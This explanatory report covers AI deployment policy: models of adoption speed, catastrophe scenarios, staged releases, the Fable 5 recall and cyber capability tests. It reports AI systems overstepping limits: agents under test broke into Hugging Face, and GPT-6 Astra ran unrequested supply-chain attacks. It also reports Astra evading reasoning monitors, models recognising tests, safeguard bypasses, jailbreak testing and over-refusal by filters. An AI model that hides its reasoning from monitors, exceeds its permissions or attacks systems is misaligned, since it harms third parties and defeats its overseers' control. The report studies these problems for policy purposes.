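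The dilemma does not determine how quickly people should adopt something that may be harmful. Two economic models give different answers because they make different assumptions about how people learn.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, imagine an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may prove disastrous. If it does, every sector using it suffers damage in proportion to the technology's capabilities, and some sectors can't switch back. They suggest schools as an example, since it may be impossible to remove chatbots from classrooms even after people learn that the chatbots harm pupils.

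Each year without a disaster makes one seem less likely. Suppose people start with a 20% belief that a disaster is coming, and that such a disaster would arrive at a rate of 10% a year. Ten quiet years would reduce the belief to about 8%. A sector should switch once

immediate gain > μ × λ × η × L,

where μ is the current belief that a disaster is coming, λ is the rate at which it would arrive, η is the chance that the sector can't switch back, and L is the present value of what a trapped sector would lose. If every sector could switch back (η = 0), the right-hand side would vanish and there would be no reason to wait. The case for delay therefore depends on irreversibility.

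In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, it is usually best to adopt the technology slowly at first, starting in the sectors where the damage would be smallest, and to speed up as confidence grows. When the possible damage is large, a faster-improving technology calls for slower adoption, because the damage grows with the technology's capabilities and a short delay sacrifices little compared with a long and prosperous future. Private firms adopt too quickly if they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman would correct this with taxes that differ by sector or, where governments can't set such taxes, with a temporary ban in the sectors with the most potential for harm.

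They also assume that people learn at the same speed however little they use the technology, arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that people learn by using it. In his two-period model, if AI is harmful, the chance of noticing this in the first period equals the rate of adoption, so a country that adopts it at half the maximum rate has an even chance of finding out.

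Suppose full adoption brings a benefit of $10 billion in each period, with a 20% chance that it also does $40 billion of damage in each period, and that future periods are not discounted. The expected net gain in the first period is $10 billion − 0.2 × $40 billion = $2 billion.

If people can reverse adoption, they should adopt AI fully at once. In the first period, they expect to gain $2 billion, and they find out whether AI is harmful. In the second, they continue only if it is harmless, so they expect to gain 0.8 × $10 billion = $8 billion, for a total of $10 billion. If they had not adopted AI in the first period, they would have learned nothing and could expect only $2 billion in the second.

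Now suppose they can expand adoption but never reduce it. If they adopt a share x in the first period, they expect to gain 2x in that period. In the second period there are three possibilities:

- AI is harmless, and they adopt it fully. This contributes 0.8 × 10 = 8.
- AI is harmful and they have noticed. They are stuck with the share x and lose 30x, which contributes −0.2 × x × 30x = −6x².
- AI is harmful and they have not noticed. They adopt it fully and lose 30, which contributes −0.2 × (1 − x) × 30 = −6 + 6x.

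The total is 2 + 8x − 6x², which is highest when x is two-thirds.

If a laboratory test could show before the second period whether AI is harmful, nobody would need to adopt it early to find out. People who could not reverse adoption should then wait. Waiting is worth $8 billion, because they adopt only if AI proves harmless, while immediate full adoption is worth $4 billion. The table also shows the same calculations for a 30% chance of harm.

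| How people learn, and whether they can reverse adoption | 20% chance of harm | 30% chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| By use, reversible | Adopt fully at once | Adopt fully at once |
| By use, irreversible | Adopt two-thirds at once | Never adopt |
| In a laboratory, reversible | Adopt fully at once | Wait for the result |
| In a laboratory, irreversible | Wait for the result | Wait for the result |

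Gans finds that with a 30% chance of harm, adoption produces an average loss in the first period. People should still adopt if adoption is reversible and use is the only way to learn, because the information is worth more than the expected loss. This explains how Gans can disagree with Acemoglu and Lensman without either side being wrong.

Gans mostly considers harms such as lost jobs, misinformation and cybersecurity threats, and his argument for speed applies poorly to catastrophes. People can learn from a harm only if they survive it and can still change course, and the first clear sign of a catastrophic flaw might be the catastrophe itself. The other model makes damage depend on which sectors use the technology, but a terrorist needs only one copy of an AI model, so slow adoption by hospitals and banks would not help much if anyone could download the weights. Preventing misuse depends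 more on who has access than on how many industries do.

Gans gives a good argument for staged deployment when people can notice the harms on a small scale. A limited release provides some of the information that only use can reveal, and a developer can still withdraw a hosted model. An open-weight release belongs in the irreversible rows of the table, where good laboratory tests are most valuable. In both rows for laboratory learning, delay helps only if somebody runs the tests in the meantime.

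### Imagining disasters and pricing them

Tests and trials look for harms that somebody has thought of. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter and colleagues propose a way to think of more. They sort possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined and those that nobody has imagined, and they want institutions to keep imagining more of the third kind.

Their model for this is a terrorism insurance programme run by the US Treasury. It asked insurers to estimate their losses from a car bomb that spreads radioactive material from a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a particular date. No such attack has taken place, but with this much detail insurers have to work out which buildings, businesses and workers it would affect.

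For AI, one team would write an equally detailed account of a catastrophe. Separate underwriters, who price risks for insurers, would then estimate how often such an event might happen and how much it would cost. An agency would combine their estimates with the record of real events, publish the result and commission another scenario. If the underwriters expected a $100 billion loss once every 200 years, the event would add $0.5 billion to the expected yearly loss. An analyst with only a 20% chance of thinking of that event unaided would underestimate the yearly loss by an average of $0.4 billion.

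The writers work separately from the underwriters because a vivid story makes an event seem probable, and someone who didn't write it finds it easier to say that it would almost never happen. But the underwriters have no real outcomes to check their figures against. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that an anxious panel could exaggerate a danger enough to cause needless restrictions. Their simplest model also treats catastrophes as independent, although they expect real attacks to cluster, for instance after someone discovers a new weakness.

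The paper's estimate leaves out harms that nobody has imagined, because the method can't measure them. The method does reduce the number of such harms, but nobody knows how many there were to begin with. People writing scenarios will tend to produce variations on disasters they already know. The paper says that a long list of scenarios may also make readers overconfident about what is missing from it, and that an AI model working against its overseers might choose the actions they had not imagined. It suggests keeping some scenarios secret for the latter reason, though secrecy would make it harder for people to learn from one another.

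Speculation helps when people have failed to imagine an event, but much less when they have imagined it and hold a false belief about why it can't happen. In 1987, before Flight 243, a writer could easily have imagined a 737 losing part of its roof. The underwriters would have asked engineers how likely that was, and the engineers would have pointed to the straps and the 150,000 test cycles. The underwriters would then have listed the scenario at a price close to zero.

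Scenarios can still be useful when nobody understands the cause beforehand, if planners consider the outcome as well as the cause. An insurer estimating what a hospital would lose in a week without computers doesn't need to know whether an attacker, a faulty repair or an AI agent switched them off. A hospital that has practised working on paper for a week is better protected against all three, and against causes that no scenario includes.

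## How staged deployment works and what each stage can show

The stage of a limited release determines what a developer can learn from it and whether the developer can still change course afterwards. Six stages cover most of what companies do, though there is no official list.

| Stage | Who can use the model | What the developer can learn | Can the developer undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The company's own staff and agents | What the model can do, and whether it keeps to its limits in real work | Yes, unless the model has already affected outsiders |
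| Outside testers | Security firms and government institutes | How well the safeguards withstand skilled attack | Yes |
| Trusted access | Vetted customers | How much the model helps defenders, and how it behaves on unfamiliar systems | Yes, by closing accounts |
| Limited public release | Anyone, but without some functions | How strangers use it, and how often the safeguards block harmless work | Yes, but with disruption to customers |
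| General release | Anyone, on ordinary terms | Rare failures and unexpected misuse | Yes, but with more disruption |
| Open weights | Anyone with suitable hardware | What outside researchers choose to publish | No |

Undoing a deployment step stops further use, but it can't take back answers the model has already given, including flaws revealed to an attacker.

A model can do harm outside the company even during internal use, before any customer has it. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the incident as a sign of growing risk. OpenAI has since added a step before internal use. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), staff could not use the GPT-6 Astra model until it had passed an alignment evaluation, which tests whether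 a model respects the limits that people set for it.

The most important boundary is between the last two rows of the table, where the developer gives up monitoring and recall. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between making a model available and making it accessible. Running Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta, took at least $200,000 worth of graphics processors by the paper's estimate, so not everyone who could download it for free could run it on their own hardware. But people can rent processors, and some smaller models run on a personal computer, so the cost of hardware slows the spread of open-weight models without stopping it.

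Developers don't always follow the stages in order, and the boundary between limited and general release is blurred. A company may call a release general while withholding the functions that worry it most.

### From GPT-2 to iterative deployment

The best-known early attempt at staging was OpenAI's 2019 release of GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, which was impressive at the time. In February, OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced that the company would release a much smaller version and withhold the full model because people might misuse it.

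That version had 124 million parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights). OpenAI's August follow-up, *GPT-2* (2019), records the release of a version with 355 million parameters in May and one with 774 million in August. Between releases, OpenAI and its partners studied the model's possible misuses and benefits.

Many academics thought the caution was misplaced. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, wrote in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) that critics said GPT-2 was nothing special and that OpenAI was holding it back to attract publicity.

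OpenAI released the full version, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. By then, as OpenAI acknowledged, other organisations had released larger language models, so further delay would probably have offered little protection. OpenAI kept to its plan partly to give other developers an example of a complete staged release.

Unlike in today's staged deployments, OpenAI published GPT-2's weights at each stage, so it could not undo any of them. It controlled the size of the model but not who could have it. Finding no misuse of a small model is also weak evidence about a larger one, because some kinds of misuse may become practical only when the model is capable enough.

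Most frontier developers now host their models, so they can instead vary who can use a model and which functions are available. OpenAI calls its approach iterative deployment. *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argues that the company learns most by releasing a model carefully, and that it can then update the model and its safeguards as it learns more about the risks. This reasoning is close to Gans's case for learning by use, and it applies just as poorly to catastrophes.

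### Claude Mythos Preview and its partners

Anthropic began more narrowly with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that finds software flaws. In April 2026 it gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits so that participants could search their own systems and open-source software without paying at first. It also promised to report within 90 days on what it had learned.

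These organisations were chosen because they maintain software that many other people use, so when one of them repairs a flaw, it protects those users as well as itself. By June, according to TechSpot, about 150 organisations had received the model and reported more than 10,000 critical flaws.

However, a restricted release depends on every participant keeping its access secure. Arab News' *Anthropic's Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that a handful of people in a private online forum gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced the programme. They had reportedly used it regularly since, though not for cybersecurity. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through an outside supplier's systems. Fortune (2026), also citing Bloomberg, reported that the group still had access about two weeks after the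 announcement.

If the report is right, the safeguard that failed was control over who could use the model, which the whole stage relied on. The consequences seem to have been mild because of what these particular people wanted to do. They could use the model but didn't have its weights, so Anthropic could still cut off their access once it had identified them. If someone had stolen the weights, trusted access would have become much closer to the last row of the table.

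Leaks also become more likely as more organisations get access. If each organisation had a 1% chance of letting an outsider in, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak would be about 39% with 50 organisations and about 78% with 150. The 1% is a made-up figure, but a programme that adds partners to help more defenders has to keep reducing the risk per partner to stop the overall risk from rising.

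### One model with two sets of safeguards

When Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, it did not plan to release Mythos Preview to the public, but it hoped to offer models of the same class once it had good enough safeguards. It released one to the public on 9 June. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that the company had found no existing safeguards sufficient less than three months earlier.

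The new release was one model under two names, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Mythos 5 went to the Glasswing partners with its cyber safeguards lifted, while Fable 5 went to everyone with the safeguards on. Misuse classifiers screened for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing model. An older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered any request they flagged. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

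Anthropic also began keeping business customers' traffic on these models for 30 days. Some attacks are visible only across many requests, and a company that deletes each request immediately can't look back for them.

Before the launch, outside testers had tried to find a universal jailbreak, a technique that lets a user work with the model as if it had no safeguards. Participants in a public contest with rewards found none in more than 1,000 hours. But the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief first round of testing, and Anthropic said it was probably impossible to rule such techniques out. It aimed to make them so slow and expensive that it could catch an attacker before the technique spread.

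### The recall of Fable 5

Three days later, on 12 June, Anthropic received a US government export-control order barring foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, whether they lived in the United States or abroad. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards. The model had then identified several software flaws and written code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this was a minor failure. In Anthropic's tests, several less capable models found the same flaws, and every model tested could produce the same demonstration.

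Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it named the models it compared, which gives others something to check. Selected US organisations could use Mythos 5 again from 26 June. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

The episode is good evidence that a company can quickly withdraw a hosted model, even one with very many users, but weaker evidence that a recall would stop a catastrophe. For three days anyone who knew the technique could have used it, and the recall did not affect code or information that users had already obtained. If the technique had been a universal jailbreak, and criminals had found it before the Amazon researchers did, three days might have been long enough to do serious damage.

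The recall was also indiscriminate. It took Mythos 5 away from the defenders for whom Anthropic had built the trusted-access stage, and it did not affect attackers who used other companies' models. A better system for identifying users would have allowed a narrower response, although an order based on nationality would still have excluded many foreign defenders.

Nobody had agreed beforehand on what should trigger a recall. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that a narrow bypass was no reason to recall a commercial model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". It argued that applying that standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases. It accepted that government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

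Anthropic then proposed, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, to grade each bypass on four points:

- how far it takes the user beyond what existing tools can do;
- how many different harmful tasks it makes possible;
- how much skill and effort an attacker needs to use it;
- how easily other people could find or obtain it.

On this scale the Amazon finding would score low on the first point, if Anthropic's comparison is right. The scale would have let the company and the government argue about the same thing, but it would not have settled the dispute by itself, because someone must still decide what score justifies a recall.

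### What the stricter filter cost

Fable 5 returned with a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic gave no figure for the increase. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* reports that users had already complained about the original restrictions.

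Some of this was deliberate, because Anthropic sets its classifiers to block a band of requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. An attacker who gets slightly past the filter then gets help only with requests in this band, not with dangerous ones. According to Anthropic, the Amazon researchers had got past the filter only for requests in this band. A wider margin gives more protection, but it also makes the stronger model refuse more often when programmers ask it to examine an ordinary bug.

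Developers can loosen such filters later. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Claude Opus 5, a subsequent model, hands cyber requests to its weaker substitute less often than Fable 5 did. But Anthropic also kept cybersecurity tasks out of Opus 5's training, so the change may be due to differences in the model as much as to a better filter.

### OpenAI's objection and its own restrictions

A week after Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, OpenAI set out a different approach to access. It wanted to admit as many legitimate defenders as possible, and wrote that it was neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It wanted to use objective criteria and increasingly automatic checks instead.

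OpenAI started its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February and was expanding it in April to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Individuals could qualify by submitting a photograph of a government identity document (Willison, 2026, *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*). Approved users met fewer refusals when they asked for security help. Those who verified more about themselves could apply for higher tiers, and the highest gave access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of the model that OpenAI had trained to refuse less.

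The objection has merit, because a hospital or a volunteer who maintains a small but widely used program may need help as much as Apple does and is less likely to be chosen as a partner. Such a restriction affected Hugging Face when it was under attack in July. It tried Anthropic's models, which refused to help, and then turned to an open-weight Chinese model, as Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*.

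Identity checks show who someone is but reveal little about what they intend to do. The checks deter people who fear being traced, but a criminal may use another person's identity, and an honest employee may work for a dishonest company.

OpenAI did not fully follow its own principle even in April, when it gave GPT-5.4-Cyber first to a limited group of vetted security companies, organisations and researchers. A report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, treated this and the Mythos programme as two restricted releases prompted by the same fear. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026), published two days later, states that defenders should have broad access, but that access should grow with trust, validation and safeguards.

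In August, OpenAI said it could not rule out a Critical cyber rating for Astra. On 1 September it gave Astra that rating, making it the first model to receive one. Two days later it released the model but reserved the most advanced cyber functions for a small group of testers. According to Forlini, the group included the US government and critical infrastructure companies that OpenAI declined to name. OpenAI planned to watch how these testers used the model and then extend access through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

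OpenAI was now deciding centrally who got the strongest defensive tools, at least for the first stage. It had a reason to limit access, since Astra was much more capable than GPT-5.4-Cyber, and the same criteria can justify wide access for one model and narrow access for another. Still, the April objection applies to the September release. Defenders outside the group could not know why others had been chosen.

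The safeguards on the public version of Astra also had drawbacks. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to bypass them, the model refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Other classifiers backed up those refusals. OpenAI also added a monitor that checks an agent's reasoning and actions and stops work that looks unauthorized, and warned that it might interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security. ChatGPT users may be able to review the action and continue, but if a business is using the model through its own software, the task just stops. OpenAI acknowledged that its limits would also prevent some legitimate defensive work (Fried, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*).

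Anthropic has meanwhile moved towards the position OpenAI took in April. On 6 October it opened an expanded programme that security teams can apply to join, with three tiers of access. The Glasswing members moved into one of these tiers. Both companies now give access to a small first group and to a wider group that people can apply to join.

### What a clean record can prove

Suppose a stage passes without any dangerous event. How safe does that show the next stage to be?

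The formula for repeated risk, run backwards, gives an answer. Let p now be the chance of a dangerous event in one session, so that n independent sessions pass without one with probability (1 − p)^n. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If no event occurs in n trials, one can say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 3/n.

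A million clean sessions are therefore consistent with a rate of up to three in a million. Over a billion sessions after public release, that rate would produce up to 3,000 events. The true number may be zero, since 3/n is only an upper limit, but a million sessions can't show that. To lower the limit to one in a billion, the developer would need three billion clean sessions, and by then the model would already be in very wide use.

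The rule applies roughly to Fable 5's 1,000 hours of testing without a universal jailbreak. If every hour had the same chance of success, the result would be compatible with a rate of up to three universal jailbreaks per 1,000 hours. Attackers who together spent 100,000 hours on the public model might then find as many as 300, though they need only one because they can share it. But the British institute's early progress suggests that the chance is not the same for every hour, since an expert may achieve as much in an hour as someone else does in weeks.

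A clean record also means only that nobody noticed a dangerous event. If monitoring detects one dangerous event in ten, the upper limit on their rate becomes ten times higher, and a million apparently clean sessions are consistent with up to 30,000 dangerous events per billion sessions.

### Why vetted partners are a poor sample

All of this assumes that the next group of users resembles the last one. That assumption fails when a developer expands beyond trusted access, because it vetted the earlier users to keep out people who would do harm.

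Let m be the share of sessions in which the user intends serious harm, and s the chance that the safeguards fail in such a session. The rate of successful misuse is then

m × s.

When partners are carefully chosen, the malicious share of sessions, m, is close to zero, so the rate of successful misuse is also close to zero however well the safeguards work. Suppose that after general release one session in 10,000 is malicious and the safeguards fail in 1% of those. A billion public sessions would then include about 1,000 successful misuses, a risk that testing with honest partners would not have revealed even over a billion sessions.

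More data from the same partners can't solve this. They could not have tested Mythos 5's cyber safeguards even by accident, because Anthropic had lifted those safeguards for them.

A developer can learn about unvetted users without giving them full access. In April, Anthropic planned to try its new safeguards first on a less dangerous Opus model. That exposes the safeguards to real attackers, but attackers have less reason to work hard on a weaker model, so a filter may look better than it is because nobody seriously attacked it. A developer can also pay skilled testers to behave like criminals, but it then has to guess how many real criminals there are and how much time they will spend.

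A developer could also release the model to a random sample of the public, but the sample would have to be large. If one user in 100,000 is malicious, there is a 90% chance that a random group of 10,000 contains none. A group of a million would contain about ten, but that would no longer be a small trial. Even then, a patient attacker could behave well until the general release.

Trusted access is a better test for unauthorized actions by the model than for criminal misuse, because an agent may ignore its limits even while working for an honest bank. The bank's experience is therefore relevant to what will happen elsewhere, but it is incomplete because other customers will give the agent different tasks and tools, and their staff may watch it less closely.

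Somebody still has to recognise a problem when it appears. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, which the company's monitors read. In tests, Astra sometimes evaded the monitors when OpenAI instructed it to. OpenAI also found that Astra broke fewer safety restrictions overall, so these findings don't prove that it was hiding misconduct, but they do make a period without detected problems weaker evidence of safety.

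### Whether stages add anything to good testing

Zach Stein-Perlman, who has studied the safety practices of AI companies, once argued that staged release of a hosted model matters less than most other precautions. He reasoned that most new models are only slightly better than those already available, so even releasing one to everyone at once increases the available capabilities only slightly. He also argued that a developer has little to gain from stages if it finds dangerous capabilities before release, leaves a margin in case it has underestimated them, builds safeguards that resist attack, and monitors for misuse.

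But his impression was that no company did all of this very well. A cautious first stage is more valuable if a company is bad at predicting what its model can do, or at preventing misuse once people have it. He also expected staging to matter more once a small advance could make catastrophic misuse possible.

The first part of his argument has held up poorly for cyber capabilities. Anthropic judged Mythos Preview far better at security work than its previous best model, and OpenAI had to use its highest risk rating for the first time with Astra. Neither model was a small step in this area. On the second part, events in 2026 mostly support his reply. Outsiders reportedly gained access to Mythos through a supplier, and Amazon's researchers found a gap in Fable 5's safeguards within days of its launch, which had followed thousands of hours of testing. Anthropic could fairly answer that the gap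 was minor, but the earlier stages had not closed it.

A developer that uses trusted access still has to test its safeguards separately, by having people attack them. If the safeguards are weak, a month with honest partners won't strengthen them, and it may make the developer more confident in them. Trusted access helps against misuse mainly by limiting who has the dangerous functions and giving defenders a head start.

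Stein-Perlman tentatively proposes first releasing a frontier model without fine-tuning (further training by the customer) or powerful scaffolding (software that gives a model tools and lets it carry out long tasks). Only trusted users, or a group small enough for the developer to monitor closely, would get full access. The restriction on scaffolding would be hard to enforce because customers usually build that software themselves. A developer can obstruct some of it by offering the model only through its own interface or by limiting how many requests each customer can make, but these limits would also hinder legitimate users, such as a hospital's security team.

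## Testing for dangerous capabilities before release

Developers run capability evaluations to find a model's dangerous abilities before release. If they could find every one, they would have much less need to release the model in cautious stages. But an evaluation only produces a score, and someone still has to decide what to do based on it.

### From a threat to a decision

Evaluators begin by choosing a specific threat. "Cyberattack" is too vague to test, so they might choose a model breaking into a well-defended company network without human help. They can't let a model try this on a real company, so they build substitute tasks, such as attacking a practice network.

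Testers then try to draw out the model's best performance, which is called elicitation. They switch off the safeguards, give the model good tools and plenty of computing time, and repeat each task, because a determined attacker won't stop after one poor attempt. Finally, they compare the result with a threshold that the developer should have set beforehand. A model above the threshold needs stronger safeguards before the developer goes further. Since tests can understate what a model can do, a careful developer acts while the score is still some margin below the threshold.

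OpenAI follows a policy of this kind, the Preparedness Framework. Its highest cyber threshold, Critical, concerns attacks on well-defended systems. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra built a complete attack on a web browser that gave it control of the underlying computer, and that it combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to turn an ordinary user's rights into full control. OpenAI concluded that Astra met the threshold, so it needed safeguards against criminals and against unauthorized actions by the model, during development as well as before deployment.

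Browsers and hardened operating systems are the kind of target that the threshold describes, so inferring the threat from this test takes little guesswork. A developer may also be unable to rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, as OpenAI was with Astra in August. If the developer responds as though the model had crossed it, that leaves a safety margin, but nobody can measure how large the margin is.

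### How firm the thresholds are

A capability threshold offers little protection if a company can change it once a model reaches it. The AI company xAI included specific capability thresholds in a draft of its safety framework. In July 2025, it released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's cyber thresholds, and a month later it removed the capability thresholds from the framework's final version.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 54%, so most companies could improve a great deal by adopting commitments that others have already made.

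All twelve frameworks scored below 25% on defining how much risk the company would accept. For example, a definition might allow at most a one in 10,000 chance per year that a model enables an attack that kills 1,000 people. Without one, outsiders can't tell how much danger remains just below a threshold. Under many of the frameworks, a company "may consider" an important step such as pausing development, which leaves it free not to.

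These scores measure what companies wrote in one document, so a company with good practices but little detail in its framework scores badly. Anthropic has also replaced the version of its policy that Stelling and colleagues assessed. But the point about discretion doesn't depend on the exact scores, because a company that promises only to consider pausing can keep that promise without pausing.

### A simulated attack in 32 steps

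The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models from several developers on the same tasks. One task, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from first exploring the network to taking it over. AISI estimates that people would need 20 hours to complete it. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

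With only ten attempts, three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Even at 7%, an attacker who made 30 independent attempts would have an 89% chance of succeeding at least once, though on a real network the early failures might alert the defenders.

In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported results for a newer version of the same model. The newer version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10. It also completed a second simulation in 3 of 10 attempts, which the earlier version had failed to do. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10. The rise from three to six could be chance, since two equally good versions would show a gap that large in the newer one's favour nearly one time in five. The improvement on the second simulation makes chance a less likely explanation. Developers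 often keep training a model after evaluators have tested it, so a margin has to cover later versions too.

The Last Ones had no active defenders and did not penalize models for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once given access.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

A practice network has the same components as a real one. Most biology tests are less realistic because they consist of questions for the model, whereas making a biological weapon requires difficult work by hand.

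In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a randomized trial of whether AI helps novices with practical laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks to complete tasks that together modelled making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 people to use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without misuse classifiers.

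The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%), so there was no sign of an advantage. But the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut a novice's chances by about three quarters or multiplied them by 2.6. The team had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people finished, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

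Other results suggested a modest benefit. In an analysis not planned beforehand, the team pooled the trial's five tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further through the procedures. Even so, both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource.

The trial by Hong and colleagues is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn beginners into competent virologists. The models had scored highly on written tests, so a test can overstate a danger as well as miss one. The trial is much weaker evidence about the models of December 2026, or about people who already have laboratory training. It also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which would make a real project harder. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst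 case.

### When a test doesn't draw out the model's best

Evaluators test a model with particular tools and a particular budget, and it may do better with more of either. They often measure the budget in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. In AISI's 32-step attack, Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens.

AISI allows only 2.5 million tokens per task for some comparisons between models. GPT-5.5 did not fully master one of the six longest tasks under that limit, but AISI found that it solved the task on every attempt without the limit. An evaluator who knew only the first result would have underestimated the model's ability.

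The extra effort can be cheap. In December 2026 AISI published results for Zero Energy, the harder simulated network that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into on every attempt. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and 73.1 million tokens, and cost $168. That price would deter few serious attackers, but a test that stopped at 2.5 million tokens would have covered only about 3% of a typical run and might have led testers to conclude that the network was safe.

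AISI also did not measure how much the model could help a skilled human attacker, who might steer it past obstacles. Its results are therefore a minimum, and nobody can reliably calculate how much to add.

### Tests that become too easy

Evaluators also run out of hard tasks. AISI estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete 80% of the time, where length is how long the task takes a human expert. In February 2026 it estimated that the horizon for cyber tasks had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. Then Mythos Preview completed all six tasks that take experts eight hours or more, on every attempt and within the token limit. The longest takes 12 hours, so the test could not show at what length the model would begin to fail.

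METR, a research non-profit that estimates AI models' time horizons on software engineering tasks, had the same problem. In May 2026 it said that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

Harder tests take a long time to build. AISI spent five months building the Zero Energy cybersecurity test and expected no model released in 2026 to solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it on its first try. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of the runs it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

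A test that is too easy can hide such a gap. In September, the security firm Irregular had given the same two older models a set of short network-attack tasks. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 100% for GPT-6 Astra, which look like a small improvement. Irregular's other tests showed a clearer difference between the models, but a developer who had results from only the short tasks would have had little reason to worry.

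GPT-6 Astra failed against Irregular's fully hardened targets but succeeded on Zero Energy, a simulated network. These results are compatible because Zero Energy had no active defenders, accidentally gave the models some extra access and ran with some standard Windows protections off. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the Zero Energy result was not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He also noted that many real networks may be less secure than the simulated one.

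Meta's framework, which Stelling and colleagues quote, counts the fully automated takeover of a company-sized network with best-practice protection as a catastrophic outcome. Zero Energy comes close to that description, but it is small and has no defenders. The developer usually judges whether a model that solves it has crossed a threshold like Meta's.

### Models that recognise a test

Models' ability to recognise tests makes one of AISI's results hard to interpret. In work published in September 2026, AISI gave models security tasks in a simulated environment and watched for unrequested attacks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed a supply chain attack, which plants malicious code in software that other people rely on, in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. OpenAI's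 cyber classifiers, which are meant to block such behaviour, were off.

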